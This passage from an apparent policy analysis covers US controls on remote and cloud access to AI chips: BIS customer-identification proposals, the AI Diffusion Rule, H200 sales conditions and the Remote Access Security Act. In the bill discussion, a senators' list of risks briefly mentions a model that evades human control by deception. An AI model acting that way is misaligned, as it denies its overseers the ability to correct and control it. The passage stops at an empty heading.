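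### Which leases the proposal would have missed

The identification duties applied to a "U.S. IaaS provider", meaning a US person that rented out computing capacity. US persons included companies formed under American law, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. The proposal therefore covered the simplest form of remote access, in which a customer in Beijing logs in to chips in an American data centre.

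The proposal would not have covered an independent Malaysian company that bought a thousand H100s and rented them to the same customer. Indosat, Datasection, Aolani and Megaspeed were not American either, so they would not have had to identify INF Tech, Tencent, ByteDance or Alibaba unless they were reselling an American company's capacity. Aivres is American, but it sold servers to these providers rather than renting them out.

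Tencent's later lease from Oracle is harder to classify. BIS excluded foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies after commenters argued that including them would go beyond Trump's order. Oracle's American parent would have had to identify Tencent if it had signed the contract, but the rule would probably not have applied if a subsidiary in Singapore had signed it and owned the machines. A subsidiary that merely resold its parent's capacity might have counted as a foreign reseller. American cloud companies could presumably have structured many of their contracts abroad to avoid the rule.

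The draft also left the conditions for buying chips unchanged, although BIS could have used them to reach the Malaysian company.

### The research case for checking customers

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, to make money laundering and terrorist financing harder. Microsoft and several researchers suggested similar checks for AI computing in 2023. Egan and Heim (2023) published the most detailed early plan, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, in the same month that Biden signed his order.

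Their scheme would have covered fewer customers than the later BIS proposal but checked them more closely. It would have applied only to customers whose total use of computing power passed a high threshold, initially the amount needed to train a model like GPT-4. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so only a handful of customers would have been affected at first. A provider would have checked each customer's directors, its owners' nationalities and the purpose of the work, and reported warning signs such as unclear funding or large amounts of data going to or from a country of concern. BIS proposed a basic check for every foreign account, including free trials.

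Egan and Heim also wanted BIS to require a licence before a provider could supply computing power above the threshold to a company on the Entity List. BIS did not include this in its proposal. The licence requirement would have required BIS to change the EAR, whereas the proposal relied on emergency powers.

They opposed a general ban on Chinese customers. They argued that American cloud companies would lose business while China developed its own chips or found computing power elsewhere. They also saw an advantage in renting, because a provider can see how much computing power a customer is using and cut off access, while a seller cannot take back an exported chip. This is a good argument about future use, but a provider cannot take back a trained model. A customer that regularly saves copies of a model during training could lose access halfway through and still keep most of what it had paid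 for.

A few weeks after BIS published its draft, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expanded the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* to give cloud companies a larger role. A company would keep records, protect its customers' models from theft, verify some facts about their work and, in some cases, refuse service. They wanted the government to extend the checks to American customers, since an American company could also build a dangerous model. Like Egan and Heim, they expected customers to move to countries with weaker rules unless other governments adopted similar ones.

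*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) addresses that problem. It proposes that governments or an international body require large providers to log each user's access and deny unverified users computing power above a set threshold. Chips could also report large-scale use automatically as a further check. The system would cover a Malaysian data centre if Malaysia took part. But its purpose is to let governments pause dangerous AI development everywhere, and a country that earns money from Chinese tenants might see little reason to join if the United States used the system mainly against China.

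### What a provider can see

The company that asked BIS about cloud computing in 2009 said that providers cannot see what their customers are running. That is largely true of programs and data, but a provider bills by the hour for each type of chip, so it can calculate the total amount of computing each customer uses. It also knows how many chips the customer ordered and how they are connected, which is a clue to whether the customer is training a large model.

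Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably recognise a large training run from billing records and basic technical data. Egan and Heim had been more cautious a few months earlier, because serving a popular model to users can also take a lot of computing power. They suggested studying network traffic patterns to tell the two apart.

| What a regulator might ask | Can a provider tell without reading customer data? |
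|---|---|
| How many chips, of what type and for how long? | Yes |
| How much computing in total? | Yes, at least as an upper limit |
| Is the customer training a model or serving one? | Probably, unless the customer disguises it |
| What data is the model learning from? | No |
| Did the customer run a particular safety test? | No |

BIS wanted reports on models that could help with hacking. A provider cannot tell from outside whether a customer's model could do this, but it can see when a customer has used a very large amount of computing power. A threshold based on computing power would therefore have made the reporting duty much easier to follow, although it would have covered some harmless models and missed small ones that specialise in hacking.

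A neocloud can't tell the size of a training run from a count of operations alone. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use, including experiments, may be two to four times what the training run itself needs. In the example of the thousand H100s, a developer billed for 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations might have used between 1.9 and 3.9 × 10²⁴ on the final run, or fewer if the chips ran below full speed. The neocloud would have to ask the developer how large the run was.

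A customer could also divide its work to stay under a threshold. Bank customers did this when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim suggest that providers issue warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. They expect few developers to be close to the threshold, because the biggest models need so much more computing than ordinary ones. Splitting a training run between two data centres at once is difficult because the chips need fast links to each other.

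Splitting a training run over time is easier. A developer could train for a month with one provider, download the unfinished model and continue with another. Each provider would see only part of the total unless they compared records. Egan and Heim propose that providers compare them, but note that competition law may limit what rivals can share. They suggest methods for finding common customers without revealing full customer lists.

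Even confidential computing, the H100 feature that isolates a customer's work, would not hide the number of chips or the length of the rental. Heim and colleagues think it might eventually help regulators by letting customers prove facts about a training run without revealing their data to the provider. Providers could not offer such proofs in 2024.

### Cost, privacy and lost business

In the draft, BIS answered objections from the 21 comments on its 2021 notice. The commenters discussed identity checks and the power to cut off customers. They did not address reports on AI training because they wrote before Biden's order.

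Most commenters were worried about the cost. Providers had no common practice for identifying customers and usually asked for little more than an email address and a payment method. BIS accepted that the rule would be a burden and proposed letting each provider design an identification programme to suit its size and risks. A provider with good security practices could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, though it would still have had to report training runs. Some commenters opposed any exemptions, arguing that they would weaken the rule.

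The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the rule would cost companies a total of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies resold cloud services. It counted 25 companies for the low estimate and added all 1,812 telecoms resellers in the country for the high one, though it said most of them probably did not sell such services.

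The high estimate may still be too low, because BIS assumed that each company would open at most 1,000 new accounts subject to the rule per year and that checking each would cost about $39. A large cloud company could easily open far more, and checking a million accounts would cost it $39 million. The threshold that Egan and Heim proposed would have avoided most of this expense, but it could also have exempted the hackers Trump's order was meant to stop, who often need only a few ordinary servers.

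BIS refused to exempt small companies because hackers could use those companies' servers instead. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), whose members include cloud providers, data centres and web hosts, filed about 40 pages on the draft in April 2024. Its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) describes most of the group's members as small or medium-sized, so without an exemption many of them could have had to comply.

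Commenters asked BIS to respect European and Californian data protection law. BIS replied that the information it wanted was either not protected by those laws or covered by exemptions. It also proposed that providers give access to the records only to employees who needed them. European regulators might not have agreed about the exemptions, since a US provider would have been collecting home addresses and login times from European customers for American investigators.

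Commenters also warned that the threat of being cut off would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. BIS replied that it had tried to keep costs to American business low, and the draft required the Secretary to consider the competitive damage before cutting anyone off. The commenters had a strong point about Chinese AI developers, who by 2025 could rent the same Nvidia chips from Indonesian, Japanese and Malaysian companies that had no duty to identify their customers to the US government. But the main American cloud companies held most of the world's AI computing power, so a customer that wanted a very large cluster quickly could not easily avoid them all.

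Some commenters doubted that the rule would work, because skilled hackers know how to get past identity checks. BIS noted the objection without answering it directly. A hacker needs a false identity only for as long as an attack lasts, whereas a company renting a thousand chips for months has to keep paying, logging in and negotiating under its assumed name. That would give a provider more chances to notice something wrong, although it can still be hard to find out who is behind a shell company.

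### What became of the proposal

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110. This removed the instruction to collect reports on large training runs, which was the part of the proposal that dealt with AI, and the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers.

Trump kept Order 13984, which he had issued in 2021. In a March 2026 Federal Register notice, he extended the national emergency behind that order and Order 14110 for another year. He listed Order 13984 among the measures taken under the emergency and marked only Order 14110 as revoked. BIS therefore still had a basis for requiring American providers to identify foreign customers. It could probably have covered some customers of resellers too, since Order 13984 mentions people who sublet cloud services.

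BIS does not appear to have used that authority to finish the rule. AGORA still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, two months after the revocation. In 2026 a company blog post, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, still described what would happen once BIS published a final version. It is unclear whether BIS has formally withdrawn the draft or left it unfinished.

American cloud companies thus still had no general duty to identify Chinese customers when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* observed that without the rule, no US export control would restrict providing cloud computing as IaaS. Only the older limits on helping with weapons or military intelligence still applied.

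## Conditions on remote users attached to chip sales, 2024 to January 2026

BIS could also influence who rented chips by setting conditions on their sale to cloud companies, since the sale was an export even if the rental was not. These conditions could bind the Malaysian and Japanese companies that the 2024 know-your-customer proposal would have missed. But BIS could attach conditions only to sales that needed its permission, and sales to those companies usually did not need it.

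### Approved data centres

In October 2024 BIS created a programme for data centre operators in countries where chip sales already needed a licence, such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2024), an operator could apply to become a "validated end user", to which sellers could ship chips without applying for a licence each time.

An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it, and explain how it controlled their access. Its government had to assure the United States that the chips would be safe. After approval, the operator had to report twice a year on its chips, its customers and what each customer used the chips for. US officials could inspect the site.

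BIS planned to add conditions to each approval letter. One example it gave was a ban on access for people working for "entities and/or countries of concern". Another was a limit on how much computing power those entities or countries could get, which is close to what BIS adopted in November 2026.

The programme could do little about the leases that journalists later uncovered. The companies that rented chips to INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance all kept the chips in countries that the programme did not cover. BIS expected only about ten applications. An operator that did not want to name its customers could build in Malaysia instead, where its supplier needed no licence.

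### The AI Diffusion Rule

Three months later, BIS tried to require a licence for the most capable AI chips almost everywhere in the world through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply.

The rule divided the world into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could keep buying chips for use within the group without a licence if they signed a certificate. BIS kept its existing strict policy for China and the other countries in Group D:5. It limited how many chips could go to all other countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, India and Poland.

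It set these limits in TPP. At about 15,800 TPP per chip, they convert to H100s as follows:

| Route for buyers in the third group | Limit in TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

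Small orders needed only a certificate from the buyer and reports to BIS. For larger orders, BIS would normally grant licences until the country reached its limit and then refuse them. It could double the limit for a country whose government promised to protect the chips.

Approved national operators had their own allowances, which did not count towards the country's limit. BIS set these so that an operator's cluster would stay about a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. Large cloud companies from the United States and the 18 partners could get a broader approval to build in many countries. They could place at most 25% of their computing power outside the favoured group, and at most 7% in any one country outside it. American companies with this approval also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

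### What owners could rent out

The rule also restricted some rentals directly. A buyer in a partner country had to certify that it would not rent chips to companies from outside the favoured group for training the largest closed models, unless BIS agreed. These were models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train and whose developers had not published the weights. Approved operators had to accept a similar restriction.

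A customer would need at least 13,000 H100s running at full speed for 90 days to reach this threshold. Chinese companies could still have rented chips for smaller training runs or to serve finished models of any size. BIS wrote that it would restrict serving models in approved data centres abroad only if it did the same in the United States.

Chinese developers might also have avoided the restriction by promising to publish their models' weights, since the rule did not control published weights. Moonshot, for example, later published the weights of Kimi K3. But a model's weights are still private during training, and BIS did not explain how a cloud company should treat a customer who intended to release them later.

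BIS also asked for less information about customers than it had in October. National operators still had to list their customers twice a year but no longer had to report what each one was doing. The large cloud companies with the broader approval did not have to submit customer lists, but had to check their customers and keep records that BIS could inspect.

### How limits on quantity would have affected rental

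The quantity limits would probably have restricted Chinese tenants more than the certificates would have, even though the limits did not mention tenants. The 36,000 Blackwell chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia are equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, nearly twice what all Malaysian buyers together could have bought under ordinary licences by the end of 2027. Megaspeed's largest orders come to about 97,000, though some of those chips may have arrived before BIS began counting in 2025.

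Smaller leases would have become harder too. The machines that Indosat bought for INF Tech would have used about 12% of Indonesia's limit. An Indonesian cloud company could still have rented its chips to a Chinese customer. But it would have had fewer to rent out, and local companies and universities would also have wanted them, so rents would probably have gone up.

Approved operators could have brought in many more chips, so the total in a country might not have fallen much. But a Malaysian operator would have had to give BIS its customer list and refuse to train the largest closed models for Chinese companies. It would also have needed an agreement between its government and the United States. For Aolani, with ByteDance as a major tenant, approval would have been far from certain.

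The rule would have had less effect on Tencent's leases. Datasection kept its chips in Japan and Australia, where the rule set no limit on quantity. Datasection would have had to sign the certificate, but it could still have rented to Tencent for most purposes. Oracle could have used the broader approval, but to put 100,000 chips in a single Southeast Asian country, it would have needed about 1.4 million similar chips in total.

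Small clusters would have remained easy to rent. A Malaysian company could have bought a thousand H100s under the exception for small orders and leased them all to a Beijing developer, because the exception did not restrict rental. Other companies could have done the same, and their purchases would not have counted towards Malaysia's limit. BIS accepted this because it was mainly concerned about clusters big enough to train the most advanced models.

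### Why the rule had so many opponents

Most of the buyers that the rule restricted had no connection to China. If a Polish developer had wanted to rent a cluster in Germany to train a very large closed model, its German provider would have needed permission from Washington. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, and close relations with Washington did not guarantee a place in it. Governments outside the group had to negotiate with the United States to get more chips for their own companies.

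Chip makers stood to lose sales in any country that reached its limit. American cloud companies would have had to plan their data centres around percentages of their worldwide computing power and turn away some customers from friendly countries. BIS expected the rule to add only about 800 submissions, but that figure excludes lost sales and the cost of building in a less suitable place.

The industry also had a strategic argument, which Nvidia made to the Journal, for keeping the world's cloud services on American infrastructure. Limiting sales to Malaysia or India would have left some demand there to other suppliers. The short-run risk was small because Huawei made far too few chips to replace Nvidia's. The risk was greater over ten years, since a country that expected to reach its limit would have had a reason to help a competitor grow.

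BIS answered some of these complaints by pointing out that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in many countries, so a control covering only a few would keep moving the problem to other countries. The later growth of Chinese leases in Malaysia and Indonesia supports that argument. But BIS could have required licences worldwide and asked about tenants without limiting how many chips Poland could buy.

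The Trump administration sided with the opponents. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) called the requirements burdensome and said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. It formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

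### The May 2025 guidance

BIS published guidance on AI training the same day. *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes three situations in which a company might need a licence:

- It supplies chips to a cloud company, knowing that the cloud company will use them to train models for a party headquartered in China or another D:5 country.
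- It transfers chips that a cloud company already has, knowing that the recipient will use them for such training.
- It is a US person and provides support or services, knowing that they may assist such training.

In each case, the licence requirement applies only if the company also knows that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS put this condition in the sentence before the list. The list itself mentions only training for Chinese parties, so a reader who skips that sentence could conclude that training any model for a Chinese company requires a licence.

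The second situation is the most interesting for rental, because an in-country transfer can take place without the chips moving. BIS now warned that a change of use could require a licence for chips that a cloud company had already installed. But it referred to use "by the transferee", which suggests that someone has received the chips, and it did not say whether a tenant who only uses them remotely counts as a transferee. BIS called the statement an update to its earlier advisory opinions, but did not withdraw its view that renting out a computer is not an export.

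Several law firms thought the statement might have more effect than its wording suggested. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* notes that it covers supplies to cloud companies outside the United States. According to Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, the statement put cloud companies on notice about Chinese customers, which could help BIS argue later that a company had known what a customer was doing. Hughes Hubbard, in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, expected BIS to rely on the part of the definition of "knowledge" that covers awareness of a high probability.

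BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is mainly about illegal shipments, but it also recommends, in a passage that Hughes Hubbard quote, that sellers give extra scrutiny to data centres above a certain size, because they might be able to supply enough chips to train models for companies in countries of concern.

The most serious threat to a foreign cloud company was being put on the Entity List. BIS warned that it could list a company for training models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses for Chinese parties, even if the company had broken no rule and didn't know about those uses. Almost any capable general-purpose model could meet that description. A neocloud on the list would struggle to buy more Nvidia chips, so the warning gave neoclouds a reason to be careful even with Chinese customers whose leases were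 legal.

The statement does not seem to have deterred many of them. Ten months later, Aolani was planning its large cluster for ByteDance. The statement also covered only training, although the BIS press release had said the guidance covered "training and inference" (inference is the use of finished models).

### Selling H200s to China

Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to sell powerful data-centre chips to China itself. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), it would now consider each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualified, but a GB300, with a TPP of about 60,000, did not.

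The change applied only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment in the United States. Sellers also had to show that the exports would not delay orders from American customers. For each chip model, the total computing power sold to China could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

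BIS attached detailed conditions on remote users. A seller had to:

- confirm that no company on the Entity List, and no military or military-intelligence user, would get remote access
- obtain and submit a description of how the buyer checked its customers
- name any intended IaaS customers located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia or five other countries
- verify, if the buyer rented out the chips, that nobody would pass model weights trained on them to users the application had not named, unless BIS agreed

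The 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies keep most customer records themselves. The January rule required the names of Chinese customers before the chips left the United States, and BIS could refuse a sale based on those names. The rule covered customers who used finished models on rented chips as well as those who trained new models.

A Chinese cloud company would find some of these conditions hard to meet. Nearly all its customers may be in China. It cannot know who will rent a chip two years later, and the rule has no procedure for updating the list. Chinese developers often publish their models for anyone to download, including companies on the Entity List. Taken literally, the condition on weights means a customer would need BIS's permission to publish a model trained on the rented chips.

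Enforcement would also be difficult. The seller would rely largely on what the Chinese buyer told it. BIS said it would routinely check relevant statements by any method it thought appropriate, but a surprise inspection of a data centre in China would need the Chinese government's cooperation. If a buyer broke its promises, BIS could refuse further sales but could not take the chips back.

### Weaker chips at home, stronger ones abroad

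From January to November 2026, ByteDance faced very different rules depending on how and where it got its chips:

| ByteDance's choice | Was a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Buy H200s for a data centre in China | Yes, with case-by-case review and conditions on remote users |
| Buy H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia | Yes, and BIS would normally refuse |
| Buy Blackwell chips for either data centre | Yes, and BIS would normally refuse |
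| Rent Blackwell chips from an independent Malaysian company | No, for ordinary commercial work |

The United States has good reasons to be stricter about chips in China. The Chinese government can take control of them, and an American supplier cannot easily cut off their use. The United States has more influence over a rented cluster in Malaysia, because the owner depends on American suppliers for new chips. This could justify asking more questions about a sale to China than about a lease in Malaysia.

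Asking no questions about the lease is harder to justify. BIS kept Blackwell chips out of China because they were more powerful, but a developer in Beijing can use that power just as well remotely. Chinese companies that wanted to keep their customers' names from the US government also had a reason to rent abroad rather than buy H200s.

Refusing H200s to ByteDance's data centre in Malaysia while considering them for one in Beijing is even stranger. Chips in Malaysia would be easier for US officials to inspect and harder for the Chinese military to take. BIS may have worried that a Chinese owner would move them, but few destinations, if any, would concern it more than China, where it was now willing to allow them.

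ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia alone would have had more than twice the computing power of all the H200s that had entered mainland China by the autumn of 2026. Grunewald estimates that there were only about 40,000 of these. The comparison treats an H200 as about equal to an H100, because it has more memory but does arithmetic at about the same speed. Rented chips did not count towards the 50% limit on sales to China.

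BIS could have asked Aolani for the same list of Chinese customers that it required from a buyer in Beijing, but only by first requiring a licence for Aolani's chips, as the Diffusion Rule would have done.

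## The Remote Access Security Act and the case for leaving rental open

The conditions that BIS attached to chip sales could affect rental only when there was a sale. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS regulate the use of a chip over a network even if nobody sells or moves the chip. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026. The Senate was still considering it that summer, and in November BIS issued its own rule without waiting for Congress.

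### How the bill works

BIS gets most of its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the act lets the President control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology under US jurisdiction, and the President has delegated this authority to BIS. The act does not list remote access to a chip among these activities.

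The House version of the *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683) would add "remote access" beside exports and transfers in the 2018 act's provisions on policy, licensing, penalties and enforcement. BIS could then require a licence for a Beijing developer's session on a cluster in Johor, much as it does for a shipment of the same chips to Beijing. It could also penalise a company that provided the session without a licence.

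The bill would restrict rentals only if BIS wrote regulations specifying the items, customers and countries covered. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk and the likely economic effects, but it would not need their approval.

A login would count as remote access only if the Secretary of Commerce had first determined that the use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. The law firm Baker McKenzie takes this as a sign that the bill might leave many cloud services unrestricted. The condition would be easy to meet for AI chips, though, because the House did not require the Secretary to publish evidence or make a separate finding for each customer. One finding about all chips in classification 3A090 might be enough.

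The House version also covers access on a "negligent basis". The wording is awkward because it describes the customer's access, not the provider's conduct. If BIS applied the standard to providers, a cloud company could face a civil penalty for failing to realise that it was serving a Chinese developer. Negligence is a lower standard than the "knowledge" that BIS's end-use controls usually require. Criminal cases would still need the same proof of intent.

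### How the two versions differ

Two Republican senators, Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, introduced their own version on 17 December 2025. The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) (S. 3519) is narrower in most respects.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of sensitive goods |
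| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and foreign subsidiaries of those companies |
| Type of access | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) |
| Risk finding | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| Expiry | None | 10 years after the bill becomes law |

The difference in the risk finding could matter most. The House version would let the Secretary act on a prediction, while the Senate version would apparently require BIS to point to something that had already happened. The senators' examples include training a model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, finds and exploits software flaws automatically, or evades human control by deception. Other examples are tools for offensive hacking and surveillance that undermines human rights.

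A strong general-purpose model does not obviously fit any of these. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand, as the White House suggested, BIS would still have had to show what was dangerous about the model. The list is illustrative, so BIS could argue for other risks. But a control that BIS can apply only after showing a danger is poorly suited to AI models, because the customer can download a model and keep it.

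The breadth of the House version also creates problems. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that remote access meant access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That is the Senate's definition, but the House text covered any foreign person, so a future Secretary could use it against a German company after finding a serious risk. The sponsors plainly have China in mind, but the House version would let BIS restrict rental by customers with no connection to China. Many governments objected to the AI Diffusion Rule because it placed similar restrictions on buyers.

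Both versions apply only when the user is in a different place from the chips. The four engineers who took hard drives from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 might therefore have fallen outside the definition while they worked inside the data centre, though it would have covered them if they had logged in from home.

### Managed platforms and hosted models

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, supports the bill but thinks the senators defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Its brief, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, points out that a company can also train a model through platform as a service, where the customer brings its data and program and the provider manages the underlying machines. The customer can end up with the same model as it would with infrastructure as a service (IaaS), where it manages the machines itself.

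IAPS wants the Senate to extend the Remote Access Security Act to platforms, including managed services on which a customer can "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. IAPS would limit the control to items on the Commerce Control List.

This is a good argument, because the exemption would be easy to exploit. A neocloud could put its own management software between a Chinese tenant and the servers and call the result a platform. Developers of the largest models often want direct control over their machines, so some would find this inconvenient, but it would be unlikely to stop a company that had carried hard drives in suitcases.

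The word "operate" might cover more than IAPS intends. It could cover a customer that runs its own model on a managed service, which is close to ordinary rental. Someone could also read it to cover a customer that uses the provider's model through an interface. IAPS treats that separately, as software as a service, in which the provider supplies the finished program.

The House version appears to cover software as a service already, and IAPS says the bill could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. The question of authority arose when the Secretary of Commerce, relying on the controls on military intelligence, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut off access to the models in response, although it was unclear whether those controls covered foreign nationals who only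 typed questions into a model. IAPS would rather have Congress set limits on such a power than leave officials to stretch rules written for other purposes.

### From the 2024 bill to the Senate

The House had passed an earlier *Remote Access Security Act* on 9 September 2024. It was part of a package led by Speaker Mike Johnson, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House*, and one stated aim was to keep Chinese customers from using American chips to develop large language models. The 2024 definition covered any foreign person but only items on the Commerce Control List. The Senate did not pass the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

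Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current House bill on 7 April 2025 with Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. On 12 January 2026 the House passed it 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*.

Both parties supported the bill but disagreed about why it was needed. Lawler blamed laws written before cloud computing became important. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, blamed President Trump for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule without a replacement.

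The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Baker McKenzie doubted that senators would think it important enough for a full debate, but suggested it might pass by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. On 30 July Freshfields reported that the Senate version was still awaiting a vote and gave the bill a "meaningful chance" of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

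By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is unclear whether the final version will cover remote access. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to pass the bill without provisions that would harm the AI chip industry. The Remote Access Security Act did not appear to have become law as of early December 2026.

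### Does BIS need the bill?

Supporters of the bill disagree about how much BIS could do without it. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a group that lobbies for a tougher foreign policy, claims that BIS has "no authority to require a license" when a foreign adversary trains a model on controlled chips remotely. A letter to senators from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) makes the more careful claim that the 2018 act "does not explicitly authorize" BIS to regulate remote access. IAPS attributes the limit to BIS's own reading of its powers in advisory opinions since 2009, which BIS can change without waiting for Congress to amend the act.

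In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoided the question by requiring a licence for the chip instead of the remote session. BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls". To that extent, FDD Action had underestimated what BIS could already do.

BIS has clear authority to apply an ordinary end-use control when a seller ships new chips to a Malaysian data centre knowing that they will serve ByteDance, because the shipment is an export or a reexport.

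A licence requirement is harder to justify when a data centre already has its chips and later takes on a Chinese tenant. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer. The owner could reply that it is still renting out computing power, as it was before. It could also point to BIS's 2023 statement that no transfer occurs while the authorised user keeps possession and control.

This method cannot cover a chip in Ohio, because a customer in Beijing can rent it without any export, reexport or transfer abroad. Either version of the bill would let BIS regulate that rental. Without the bill, the government would need another legal authority, such as the emergency powers behind the unfinished 2024 proposal.

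A court would probably start with the wording of the 2018 act. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. A cloud company would argue that BIS had told the industry for 17 years that renting out a computer was not an export. It might add that Congress would not be debating whether to give BIS a power it already had, although courts usually give little weight to bills that have not passed.

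The company might struggle to get that far. The 2018 act exempts most of BIS's work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge regulations. The company would probably have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers, or wait for a penalty and contest that. Judges also tend to be cautious about overruling the government on national security, and a neocloud that wants a licence for more chips has good reason not to sue the agency that issues it.

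BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This unusual origin probably would not help a challenger much, because the 2018 act gives the power to the President, who can presumably ask other officials to draft the rule.

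The rule is therefore likely to survive for new shipments, but less certain to survive for chips already in place. BIS would be in an even weaker position if it tried to punish old leases. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users as "significant but contestable", and the owners of those data centres could cite BIS's own opinions in their defence.

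Passing the bill would settle much of this, but the Senate version could start a new dispute. That version covers IaaS customers from four countries, while BIS's rule covers direct or indirect access for companies from all of Group D:5. A company might argue that Congress had set the limits of remote access controls and that BIS could not use chip licences to go further.

### The arguments for leaving rental open

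Twenty-two House members voted against the bill, but no one spoke against it in the debate. The case for leaving rental open comes mostly from researchers and the industry.

The main security argument for leaving rental open, which Egan and Heim made in 2023, is that a cloud company can monitor a Chinese customer and cut it off, while a seller loses control of the chip. This argument is persuasive if the alternative is selling the chip to a company in China, as the United States has allowed for H200s since January 2026. Someone who supports those sales would need a good reason to object to a Chinese company renting the same chip in Malaysia.

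Rented chips also stay outside China, so a military user would have to send its data to machines that a foreign company controls, and would probably be reluctant to send anything secret. Rental therefore seems less useful for secret military work than for ordinary commercial training. This advantage disappears if the chips do not stay where they are supposed to be, and Nvidia's inspectors at first could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips.

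Renting out chips also earns American companies money. Tencent's lease from Oracle is worth about $1.4 billion a year. When an Asian company owns the chips, it keeps the rent, but Nvidia still makes the sale. Nvidia wants the world's cloud services to run on American infrastructure, and the Bureau of Industry and Security itself is committed to promoting American technology abroad for legitimate commercial purposes.

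A ban might cost Nvidia little while chips are scarce, because it could sell them to someone else. The US government evidently thought supply was tight in January 2026, since its H200 rule in the Federal Register (2026) protected American customers' share of factory capacity. A cloud company that had built a data centre for a particular Chinese tenant would have much more to lose. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) also points to the cost of compliance, since cloud companies have organised their business for nearly twenty years on the understanding that computing power is not an export.

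The argument about dependence is that Chinese developers who can rent Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them and buy fewer chips from Huawei. This is probably partly true, at least for training. But some developers already train abroad on Nvidia chips and run the finished models at home on Chinese ones, so renting does not keep them dependent on Nvidia for everything. The dependence is also of limited use to the United States, because threatening to cut Chinese companies off gives them a reason to prepare for losing access.

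### The arguments for restricting it

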